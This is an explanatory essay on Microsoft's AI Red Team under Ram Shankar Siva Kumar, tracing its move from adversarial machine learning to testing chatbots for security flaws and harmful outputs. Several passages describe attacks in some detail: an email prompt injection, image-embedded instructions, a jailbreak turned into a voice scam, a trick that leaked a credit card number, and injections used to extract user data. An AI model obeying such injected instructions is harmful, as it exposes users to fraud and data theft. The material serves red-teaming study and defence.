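# Ram Shankar Siva Kumar on what AI red teaming is and should be

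## Attacking machine learning systems before chatbots, 2018 to 2022

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems before release to find their failures. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attackers would. AI red teaming applies this method to AI models and the products that contain them, but people in the field disagree about what the term should cover. Siva Kumar now favours a broad definition. He holds that the work should cover harmful outputs as well as security flaws, that it should imitate both real attackers and ordinary users, and that it is never finished. Until 2022, however, his team worked mainly on security, and the systems it attacked did jobs such as recognising images or allocating servers.

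### Where red teaming came from

Red teaming is older than computing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft feature by Ray from July 2024, dates the term to such exercises. The National Security Agency used red teams against classified computer systems in the 1980s, and the idea then spread through commercial cybersecurity. By 2014, Microsoft had a red team attacking its own cloud services, under a strategy that Microsoft's *Red teaming using cutting edge threat simulation* calls "Assume Breach".

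In routine testing, an engineer lists what the software should do, or which known faults it might contain, and checks each item. A red team starts with something an attacker wants, such as customer records or an outage, and uses any route that leads there, including a phishing email or an unguarded office door. It also tests whether the defenders notice. Microsoft says its own red teaming aims to identify risks, uncover blind spots and validate assumptions. A checklist is poor at the last two because the people who write it usually share the assumptions being tested.

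### The panda and the shrug

Systems that learn from data have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks, and adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such systems and of defences against them. Its best-known exhibit is a photograph of a panda. An image classifier labelled the photograph correctly. Researchers then altered the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing the changes so as to push the classifier towards a mistake, and it labelled the new picture a gibbon. (Siva Kumar has dated the result to 2016, but Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy posted the paper behind it in December 2014.)

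The weakness came from the interaction between the training data and the training method, not from a faulty line of code that a programmer could correct. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that fixing such a weakness may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its ordinary job, and may not be feasible.

In *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, an April 2025 column in the trade outlet SC Media, Siva Kumar recalled that industry professionals shrugged off the panda example and thought the principle did not apply to their own systems. His survey of 28 organisations supports this account. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and that security analysts generally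 thought of the danger as futuristic. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites the same survey as finding that only 6 of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building models that resist attack.

But the same 2023 paper defends some of the reluctance. Resistant models cost more to train and make more errors on ordinary inputs, so rushing to build them would probably do most companies more harm than good. There was also little public evidence of real attacks, although Microsoft wrote in 2020 of a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over the previous four years. Musser and colleagues reviewed the case studies that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had collected by September 2022 and found only one real-world attack of a type academics study. The target was Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations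 on Twitter. Users coordinated to feed it abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Hyrum Anderson came to Microsoft around the start of 2020 to lead the effort jointly with Siva Kumar. On a company podcast, Security Unlocked's *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), he conceded that attackers were not yet using the sophisticated algorithms of the research literature, since guessing worked well enough. He distinguished the risk, which he thought was everywhere, from the threat, which so far existed in niches such as fraud and content moderation. He argued for acting early because once defenders block the easy tricks, attackers will turn to the algorithms, which are already free to download.

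Siva Kumar and Anderson took the subject to a general audience in their book *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (2023). The book suggests, at least in its discussion of another celebrated result, that sophisticated attacks are harder than people think and crude ones are easier. In that result, stickers on a stop sign led a vision system to read it as a speed limit. Siva Kumar and Anderson are less enthusiastic about it than the headlines were. They write that the attack sounds simple, but the researchers had designed the stickers specially and placed them precisely. They contrast it with a scene from a children's film in which robots break down at the sight of a pug strapped to the front of a car. They call the film's picture of AI quite realistic, since using an unexpected object to confuse a machine takes no mathematics.

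### A team for security failures

Accounts of when the team began differ by a year. According to Siva Kumar's column, he founded it in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, also gives 2018 as the team's official start, as does Ray. But an apparent repost of the Microsoft feature by ABES, a Brazilian software association, gives 2019, and Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* dates AI red teams at large technology companies from 2019. The accounts may describe different stages. Anderson said that Siva Kumar had championed the work inside Microsoft for several years before Anderson arrived, and also that on arrival "I was the red team". This suggests that the effort began in 2018 but took some time to acquire people who could run operations.

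In his column, Siva Kumar describes the mandate as using "any means necessary to cause AI systems to fail". Failure then meant a security failure, a breach of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. He and his colleagues had skilled hackers and nation-states in mind as adversaries, and he recruited cybersecurity experts to play them, as Microsoft did for its other products. In 2021 Anderson said that it was also a risk if a translation service didn't work in every language or a face detector didn't work for everyone, but that his team dealt with somebody "trying to deliberately cause my system or company or business harm".

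The team's security work was broad. Siva Kumar told Tech Brew in 2022 that one member might look for holes in open-source software while another tried to steal the model or reconstruct its private training data. The team targeted the data, the software and the larger surrounding system, "not just the ML model." Projects lasted from six weeks to three months. In one, team member Amanda Minnich took control of a partner's system by feeding it a sequence of images on a loop, much as burglars in films replay old security footage.

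### The attack on a cloud service

SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a summary of press coverage of a talk by Anderson, describes one early operation against a model that assigned hardware to customers' requests in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The team rebuilt the system offline and searched the copy for adversarial examples, inputs crafted to make the model err. It found some that could lead to a denial of service, in which legitimate users can no longer get what they need. Anderson's advice afterwards included checking that the model was not allocating too many resources, which suggests that the attack made it give too much to one request and leave less for the rest.

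A Microsoft entry on the *Case Studies Page* of a public catalogue of attacks probably describes the same exercise and follows it one step further. In that entry, the attackers used a valid account to find the model file and the training data they needed, searched for adversarial examples offline, and then replayed them against the live service through an exposed interface. This is consistent with Anderson's recollection of his first engagement, in which two experienced members of the Azure red team found the model, he tinkered with it until it broke, and they completed the operation.

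Most of that chain is ordinary intrusion. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) concluded that access control and permissions remained the most significant protection for machine learning systems, and that awareness of the danger was low outside security products.

Siva Kumar credits the team's early work with showing that adversarial machine learning techniques were "relevant and practical" and that protecting customers required systematic investment. This operation would likely persuade a doubter who was unconvinced by the panda example. The model sat inside the company, where its owners could assume no outsider would reach it, and the damage was an outage, which would matter to a cloud engineer.

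### A taxonomy, a matrix, a tool and a checklist

Siva Kumar wrote that the team decided to "open source everything": its process, its taxonomy of failures and its tools. Each publication had a different audience.

The taxonomy *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* came out of a collaboration with the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard and gave engineers and policymakers a common list of the ways machine learning systems fail. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for its engineers, refers to the taxonomy and includes an instruction to assume that someone has already tampered with their training data.

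Microsoft and MITRE produced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix for security analysts in October 2020, with contributions from other organisations including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. It arranges attacks on machine learning in the same format as ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques, so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. They seeded it with attacks that they had vetted as effective against systems in real use. Microsoft reported from its own experience that stealing a model is seldom the attacker's final aim, because attackers use the stolen copy to work out how to evade the original. Two researchers did this to Proofpoint, an email security product. They built a copy of its filter from the scores it attached to messages, found emails that fooled the copy, and got them past the real one. Microsoft also reported that attackers mix the new techniques with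 old ones such as phishing.

Counterfit, a command-line program that automates attacks on machine learning models, followed in May 2021. Mackie (2021) reported in *Microsoft Lets Orgs Test Their AI Systems by Attacking Them* that it runs attacks at scale against models in the cloud, on a company's own machines or on small devices, whatever kind of data they handle. Will Pearce, who led the red team's operations, had first built it for his own use. MITRE later connected Counterfit to its own software for simulating adversaries.

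Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) presents a risk assessment framework, released that December, to help organisations audit, track and improve the security of their AI systems. The framework lists the threats at each step of building a system and gives guidance for them. Its main argument, according to Dark Reading's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022*, is that companies cannot and need not create a separate process for AI security, and should work it into their existing processes. The threat matrix rests on the same assumption, that attacks on AI were a new part of information security and that existing security staff could learn to handle them. That assumption held until the team got access to GPT-4 in 2022, when, by Siva Kumar's account, the tooling, taxonomy and processes stopped working.

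### Whether testing someone else's system is a crime

Microsoft's team had permission to attack the company's systems, but outside researchers usually have no such permission. Siva Kumar's early position on disclosure starts with these outsiders, because researchers who fear prosecution neither test a system nor report its flaws. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), which he wrote with Jonathon Penney of the Citizen Lab, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School, examines the legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute.

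One provision of the Act forbids obtaining information from a computer by access that is unauthorised or "exceeds authorized access". Another forbids knowingly sending code or commands and thereby intentionally damaging a computer, where damage includes any impairment of a system's integrity or availability. Federal appeals courts had split over the access provision. Four circuits held that a legitimate user could break the law by using a system for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching its terms of service, while three held that a user broke it only by getting round a technical barrier.

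The authors imagined a researcher who is a paying customer of an image recognition service, with terms of use modelled on Google's, and asked which attacks would expose that researcher to liability. Siva Kumar and colleagues answered as follows:

| Attack | What the researcher does | Access provision, narrow reading | Access provision, broad reading | Damage provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
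| Model inversion | Infers private features of the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | Infers whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task its owner never intended | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data the model learns from | No | Possible | Yes |
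| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model on its way to users | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software exploit | Uses a conventional flaw in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panda trick, then, was probably safe everywhere. Stealing a model might be lawful in California and a federal offence in Texas.

The Supreme Court was about to hear *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who had searched a police database to sell what he found. The authors predicted that the Court would choose the narrow reading and argued that this would improve security, because companies that could no longer rely on their terms of service would have to build technical defences. They called expansive terms a possible form of "security theater", since such terms deter conscientious researchers but not criminals. Companies that suffered losses could still sue under state law.

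The Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren* matched the prediction. As Musser and colleagues summarise the decision, users who may access information do not commit unauthorised access merely by using it in a way the terms of service forbid. This removes most of the danger in the broad reading but does not affect the damage provision, so on the 2020 analysis a researcher who poisons or reprograms a live system without permission still runs a risk. The Justice Department reduced the practical danger further in May 2022 by telling its attorneys to decline to prosecute good-faith security research. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes the law's application to attacks on AI as a significant open question, and notes that breach-of-contract claims have begun to fill the gap that *Van Buren* left.

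### Who should hear about a flaw that nobody can fix

In July 2022 Siva Kumar helped organise a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology convened with a Stanford programme. It brought together security practitioners, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials. Musser, Siva Kumar and colleagues published the workshop's conclusions in April 2023, cautioning that individual authors did not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

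They found that organisations that discovered a vulnerability or observed an attack rarely told anyone, including peers, suppliers, users and the government. There was no trusted forum for sharing this information in confidence. Many security teams could not have recognised an attack on a model. As of September 2022, the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public register of software flaws, held one entry for a machine learning model, the Proofpoint case. Several participants thought incentives made this worse, because flaws in AI attract so much attention that a company may prefer not to look for them.

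The workshop recommended sharing such information through arrangements ranging from informal meetings to permanent organisations, and extending existing security processes to AI. It advised against new anti-hacking laws aimed at attacks on AI, partly because they might be too broad, as the old one was. It also observed that a company can spare researchers much of the legal risk by inviting them to probe its products through a disclosure programme. Both points are consistent with the 2020 paper.

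Coordinated disclosure was the hard case. It is the custom of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public, and it assumes that the flaw can be fixed. One participant argued that where no patch is possible, more secrecy is desirable because publication only helps attackers. Another argued that a period of secrecy is useful because it gives the vendor time to produce a patch, and that if no patch is coming, users should learn of the flaw promptly so they can protect themselves. The participants generally agreed that the nature of AI flaws may strain some parts of the custom, but they did not agree on whether or how to change it. They also disagreed about how transparent to be, and many stressed that transparency should not mean announcing every vulnerability to the public. The published account does not name the two speakers, so neither view can safely be attributed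 to Siva Kumar.

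## Adding harmful outputs to security testing, 2022 to 2023

The AI Red Team got access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, before the public release of ChatGPT. Siva Kumar wrote in his SC Media column that the team's intuition about how AI systems fail "broke" at that point, and that "we had to start all over again". He and his colleagues had to reconsider what it meant to attack an AI system, who would do it and what damage could follow.

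He does not explain what went wrong with each tool, but much of it follows from language models producing free text. A program can check thousands of times, unaided, whether an attack has made an image classifier give the wrong label, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's paragraph amounts to dangerous advice. The team had also organised its work around breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a chatbot that writes a racist joke on request does not obviously breach any of them.

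The range of attackers also widened, because people could misuse a chatbot with ordinary language, without the mathematics needed to fool a classifier with an altered photograph of a panda. Siva Kumar told WIRED in 2023, in *Microsoft's AI Red Team Has Already Made the Case for Itself*, that some new attacks needed only "a teenager with a potty mouth, a casual user with a browser". The team still had to worry about nation-states, and the worst outcomes had become more serious. He wrote in the column that the team now checks, before a foundation model reaches customers, that the model cannot produce things like a recipe for aerosolising botulinum toxin.

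In the podcast interview Afternoon Cyber Tea's *AI* (October 2023), Siva Kumar said his team had spent three years building "significant muscle around identifying security failures", and he now wanted to add responsible AI failures to that work. He called AI old wine in a new bottle for security professionals, though he also expected it to change a lot. The 2025 phrase "start all over again" therefore probably overstates the break with the earlier work.

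Part of the new expertise came from another group at Microsoft. Ray reports that Forough Poursabzi had been leading researchers who studied whether generative AI could cause harm, through deliberate misuse or through problems that developers had overlooked in training. According to Ray, Poursabzi's group and Siva Kumar's quickly saw that they would be stronger together and joined forces. The combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Siva Kumar told WIRED that it took time to make the case for a double mission.

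### The August 2023 post and Bing Chat

Microsoft set out the new approach in August 2023, in a post that describes the team and five lessons from its work. The post credits five contributors, including Poursabzi and Minnich but not Siva Kumar. He may still have written it, since authors rarely thank themselves, so it is safest to attribute the wording to Microsoft. He made the same main points in interviews from the same period.

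Microsoft calls AI red teaming "an umbrella term for probing both security and RAI outcomes", where RAI stands for responsible AI. In the company's usage, a responsible AI harm is harmful output, such as stereotyping or the glorification of violence, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Security testing still covered older threats such as model theft, and added new ones such as prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys instructions slipped into its input, often inside a document or message.

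Microsoft's main example is Bing Chat, the GPT-4 chatbot it built into its search engine. Before release, dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours looking for failures, in addition to the usual software security checks. Responsible AI experts had already red teamed GPT-4 by itself.

Testing a model on its own, such as GPT-4, shows early on how people might misuse it, what it can do and which products it would suit, and the developers can use the findings to improve the next version. Testing a product also covers everything around the model, which for Bing Chat meant the entire search experience, including safety mechanisms that GPT-4 alone did not have. Each kind of test can miss problems that the other finds. A search chatbot reads web pages, for instance, so a hostile page might carry hidden instructions that a tester typing into the bare model would never meet.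 Product testing can miss a dangerous answer because the product's filter may block it, though the same model would give that answer freely in another product.

The testers also had to play benign users, who set off a failure without meaning to, because Microsoft wanted to know what Bing Chat would produce for regular users as well as for an adversary. This departs further from traditional red teaming than the longer list of harms does. A benign user has no goal that the defenders want to frustrate, so the tester has to imagine an ordinary conversation that goes wrong.

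Results also go out of date quickly. A chatbot's developers may respond to feedback by rewriting its metaprompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. In Microsoft's experience, AI systems change faster than traditional software, so the company recommends several rounds of red teaming, along with automated measurement and monitoring over time.

The failures the team finds seldom have a single fix. Microsoft compares the problem to phishing, which companies fight by both hardening computers and detecting malicious links. For a chatbot, the defenses include classifiers that flag harmful content, a metaprompt that steers the model, and limits on how far a conversation can drift. According to Ray, the red team passes an issue to a separate measurement team, which assesses how serious the threat is, and other groups then deal with it.

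### How many tries it takes

A language model can give different answers to the same input because its designers allow some randomness in the choice of words. Microsoft therefore warns that a prompt may fail on the first attempt and succeed on a later one.

Suppose that an attack works on average once in every 100 tries, and that each try is independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.99^n, so the chance that a tester sees it work at least once is 1 − 0.99^n. That chance is about 63% after 100 tries and reaches 95% after about 300. If the attack works only once in 1,000 tries, the tester needs about 3,000 tries to reach 95%.

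Rare failures still matter because a popular product gets so many tries. If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, a million conversations containing it would produce about 10,000 failures. An attacker can keep resubmitting the same prompt, and benign users unknowingly repeat one another's questions. Finding rare failures also takes many tries, which explains Microsoft's investment in automation, since few people will type the same prompt 300 times. Constant changes to the system complicate this testing, because if developers rewrite the metaprompt after 150 tries, the next 150 test a different system.

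### One discipline or two

Siva Kumar argued that red teams should look beyond his own field of security and test for both kinds of failure. "If you take only the security mindset, that may not be sufficient," he told WIRED, and he called the search for both "the holy grail of AI red teaming". A year later he told Microsoft's feature writer that security, responsible AI and AI safety were "different facets of the same coin". He wanted "a universal, one-stop-shop look at all the risks" before a system reached a customer. On the podcast he said, for example, that while the team checked whether an adversary could steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it should also check whether the model would generate content that incites violence or promotes self-harm.

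There is also a practical argument for having one team test both security and content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. People usually associate jailbreaks with offensive text, but Siva Kumar wrote in his column that attackers also use them for security exploits, such as deleting tables from a database. Separate security and content teams might each see only half of such a problem. I find this argument better than the one about customer convenience because it is based on how the attacks work.

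The same route can lead to security failures and harmful outputs, but testers need different standards to judge whether each has occurred. Whether someone stole a model's weights is a matter of fact, while people disagree about which jokes are hateful. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues based much of their criticism in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) on this difference. They examined six publicised exercises, including the one on Bing Chat, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming was for, what it should test, who should do it or what should happen to the results. In their view, the term may be a valuable "big-tent idea", but offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

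Some of their evidence directly concerns Microsoft. None of the six exercises led a company to withhold a model. Some early work that companies called red teaming was open-ended exploration of what a model could do, with little attempt to break it. They cite one of their two sources on Bing Chat for this. But they found that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They criticise the term as too vague to use in regulation, but they don't call the work useless.

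Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by whether people would agree that the risk was a risk. They counted hate speech and bomb-making instructions as disputed risks, and leaks of private data as an agreed one. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones, and they worry that work on disputed risks draws effort away from agreed ones. A combined team has to divide its effort between the two whenever it plans a week's work. Siva Kumar answers some of Feffer and colleagues' questions by specifying which failures count, whom the testers should imitate and whether they are testing a model or a product. He leaves open how to divide the hours, whose judgement settles a disputed case, how much risk is acceptable and who can stop a release. In their 2025 paper, he, Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that responsible AI harms are hard to measure.

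Three of the same critics later co-wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming". Attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it. Yet in the research that Sinha and colleagues cite, none of the 69 papers on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component, while the 99 on AI red teams skipped stages such as scanning a system for weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt the older field's explicit models of an attacker, agreed rules of engagement and mature tools. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software and that security's habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field, but reply that attackers do not distinguish between AI and other software.

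Siva Kumar accepts a good deal of this. He said in CRN's *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable* in January 2025 that "traditional security vulnerabilities just don't disappear". Sinha and colleagues don't exclude social harms either, and advise a team that takes these on to consult psychologists, sociologists or chemists. The benign user is the main difficulty, because Sinha and colleagues define red teaming by its imitation of adversaries, and a distressed person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot is not an adversary. Siva Kumar calls the search for such cases red teaming, though it could also be called safety testing. Somebody has to do it under either name, but a cyber red team that kept strictly to its models of attackers would probably not think to.

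### Red teaming becomes White House policy

While specialists argued about the term, the US government began to rely on it. On 21 July 2023, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), seven companies accepted voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had brokered. The text appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its opening item is a promise of "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The areas to cover include "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns", with "bio, cyber, and other safety areas" as examples. Companies also agreed to give significant attention to:

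- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as help with making weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

Like Siva Kumar's definition, the commitments put security and social harm under one heading. But much of their list concerns harm a powerful model could do to the world, while his 2023 examples mostly concern harm a product might do to its users or its owner. The commitments also require outside testers, whereas he was describing a team inside a company. They applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That frontier included GPT-4, so the commitments would not have covered Bing Chat, which ran on it.

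The companies promised to publish their red-teaming procedures and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, for example through bug bounties. PBS noted that the published terms did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft endorsed the whole White House list and added promises of its own. It pledged that qualified experts "independent of the product teams" would red team high-risk systems before release, and that it would share summaries with "key stakeholders as appropriate".

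"Independent" has a limited meaning here. Microsoft promised outside testers only for new, highly capable models that it might train itself. For OpenAI's models, it would refer customers to whatever results OpenAI made available, and for high-risk products, the testers could be Microsoft employees on a different team. That October, Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) presented the AI Red Team as such a group and reported that its work advanced the White House commitment. The arrangement fits Siva Kumar's picture of a team that examines whole products before customers get them, but it does not remove the conflict of interest that Feffer and colleagues describe, in which an internal team may never recommend blocking a release and an external team may recommend it without the power to enforce it.

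### Two thousand hackers in Las Vegas

In August 2023 the White House backed a public exercise at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people tried to break eight language models over three days, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. Each had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops and chose from 20 challenges. Getting a model to make a false claim about a historical figure earned 20 points, for instance, and getting it to show bias against a group of people earned 50, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*, an NPR report.

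Ben Bowman, a cybersecurity student who had never worked with AI, reached the top of the leaderboard by getting a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. He told it that his name was the number on file, then asked it what his name was. This was a breach of confidentiality, a traditional security failure, but he achieved it with a simple trick, which supports Siva Kumar's view that the new attackers need little technical skill. The leaderboard also included both security failures and harmful outputs, as his definition of AI red teaming does.

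The format was less like Siva Kumar's. The organisers had decided in advance what would count as a failure, and a 50-minute session leaves little time to learn how a system works. Feffer and colleagues found that people working under time limits tend to stay with attacks that succeed easily, so harder areas may go untested. A crowd brings variety, but *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, treats who should take part as an open question.

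Siva Kumar was enthusiastic that autumn about wider participation. "Anybody with a browser can go and red team these large language models," he said on the podcast, speaking generally and not about DEF CON. He expected newcomers to bring perspectives that the security field had lacked. The abstract for his October talk, Stanford HAI's *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023), cites the DEF CON event as a sign of the field's popularity and then raises the question of what it even means to red team an AI system. On the podcast, he was similarly neutral about the White House, saying that AI safety and security were in vogue and that the White House and the companies were on board.

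### The definition in the executive order

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), of 30 October 2023, officially defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's flaws, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Dedicated teams "that adopt adversarial methods" most often do the testing, and they look for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" and risks from misuse.

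The order and Siva Kumar agree on harmful outputs, but the order is looser about method. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* says that the definition is not limited to security and does not necessarily require adversarial attacks. Siva Kumar's definition does not always require an adversary either, but it does require testers to play a role. In his column he describes red teaming as an effort to "push beyond measurements by emulating real-world attacks", with testers acting as attackers or as everyday users who stumble on a failure. A company that ran a fixed list of questions through its model could plausibly claim to have met the order's definition, but it would not have met Siva Kumar's.

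Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition did not specify who should take part besides the developers, what resources participants should have, how they should report their findings, or whether red teaming was enough by itself. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce and other officials to develop guidelines for such tests, which might have answered some of these questions. The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

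## Imitating real attackers and users instead of running fixed tests, 2024 to 2025

In their January 2025 paper on red teaming 100 products, Siva Kumar and 25 colleagues made their fullest case against relying on fixed lists of questions. By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, including both models on their own and applications built on them, such as copilots and plugins. Because the paper has so many authors, its views are best read as the team's, but Siva Kumar is one of its two listed contacts and repeated much of the argument in his own column.

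### Working back from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation in five parts:

- the system: the model or product under test
- the actor: the person the testers imitate, who may be malicious or a benign user
- the techniques: the methods that person uses, which the team labels with terms from MITRE's catalogues where it can
- the weakness: the flaw that lets the techniques work
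- the impact: the damage that follows.

Their example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to ignore its earlier orders and show a malicious link. The scammer is the actor and the technique is prompt injection. The weakness is that language models are poor at separating their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might steal the user's data or install malware.

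The team starts its planning with impact, although impact comes last in the list. Testers first consider what damage the product could do in the real world, then look for ways somebody could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting with an attack and looking for somewhere to try it.

Red teams can narrow the search by considering what the model can do and where people will use it. For instance, attackers sometimes disguise a request in an encoding, but testing a small model this way wastes time if the model cannot read it. The setting matters because the same model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping somebody write fiction.

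### Simple attacks on whole systems

Much academic work on attacks relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would shift the model's output. A program can use them to calculate the most damaging change, as the researchers did with the panda. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to try simpler methods first. Gradient methods take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Real attackers also have easier options. Their paper cites an analysis of 100 web pages that may have fooled a phishing detector. On these pages, attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo.

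Siva Kumar also reported in his SC Media column that his team had searched forums where people trade jailbreaks, including parts of Reddit, Discord and 4chan. Role-playing jailbreaks written by hand were rampant, but the team found none of the strings of text that optimisation programs generate. This is good evidence about hobbyists but weaker evidence about nation-states, which have no reason to post their methods on such forums.

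The abstract of *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 ICML workshop talk, contains a similar complaint about research priorities: optimised attacks have taken up a disproportionate share of the literature, while researchers have mostly ignored attackers who work over several turns of conversation.

The team also prefers to attack whole systems. In one operation, testers used prompt injections in a less widely used language to find a product's internal functions. They then used a hidden instruction to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the injections by hand. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this failure.

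Some failures do not involve the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the fragments in which the service sent them, a flaw that safety training could not have fixed.

### What benchmarks miss and what they do better

A safety benchmark can measure only harms that someone has already defined. When language models became more persuasive, the team began to explore how criminals might use that ability, something no existing benchmark could have shown. Benchmarks also tend to ignore context, even though one set of questions cannot cover both a hospital's records and a novelist's drafts.

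Benchmarks are much better than red teaming for comparison, because researchers can put the same questions to every model and easily repeat them after each update. A red team that spends six weeks on one product and three months on another learns a lot about both, but cannot easily say which is safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept this. Partner teams at Microsoft run the standard benchmarks, and the red team's discoveries can supply material for new ones. The paper doesn't report a trial of both methods on the same product, so it doesn't show how much benchmarks miss.

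Siva Kumar objects to treating a completed list as proof that a product is safe, but not to lists themselves. His team had published checklists and frameworks for years, and in January 2025 he told CRN that the time for high-level principles was over: "Show me tools. Show me frameworks." He wanted a contractor hired to test an AI system to have examples and "seed prompts", ready-made inputs to start from.

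### Five cases

The paper illustrates its method with five operations on unnamed products.

| System | Person imitated | What the testers did | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Malicious user | Placed harmful instructions inside an image | The model usually refused such requests as text but often complied when they were in the image |
| Advanced language model | Scammer | Jailbroke the model and connected it to speech software | A demonstration of an automated voice scam |
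| Chatbot | Person in distress | Held conversations about grief, depression and self-harm | No results; the team was still writing guidelines for judging replies |
| Image generator | Ordinary user | Requested scenes, such as a secretary with a boss, without specifying gender | Four sample images, but no totals |
| Video-processing application | Malicious user | Uploaded a specially crafted file | An outdated component exposed internal resources; the developers updated and isolated it |

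In the gender-bias test, the team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people's genders by hand. Fifty images are enough to reveal a strong tendency to draw bosses as men but too few to measure a slight one, because the margin of error on a proportion near one half is about 14 percentage points. The paper gives no totals, so readers cannot tell whether the team found a strong tendency or a slight one.

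These cases show that certain failures are possible, which takes only one clear example of each. The video case also supports the argument for testing whole systems, because the fault was in ordinary software. But Microsoft chose which operations to describe, and the paper doesn't report how often the team found something serious, how often it found nothing, or what it missed. The cases therefore can't show how common such failures are, or that this approach finds more of them than another would.

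### PyRIT and the people who use it

By 2024 Microsoft was releasing too many AI products for the team to test entirely by hand. It built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, and released it free to the public that year. PyRIT supplies sets of prompts, converts them into other forms such as encodings, sends them to a target and scores the replies. It automates the many tries needed to find rare failures and can run attacks in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another model complies. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could also use such a tool.

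They give people the work that depends on judgement, such as deciding which risks matter and recognising a new type of harm. They report that a language model can score replies for hate speech or explicit sexual content fairly well but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team has called on specialists. Culture also matters. Microsoft had done the safety training for its Phi-3.5 models only in English, but when the team tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the training carried over surprisingly well to the other three. The team did not assume that this would hold for languages with less training data, or that people everywhere would agree on what is harmful. Siva Kumar wrote that his team included fluent speakers of 17 languages.

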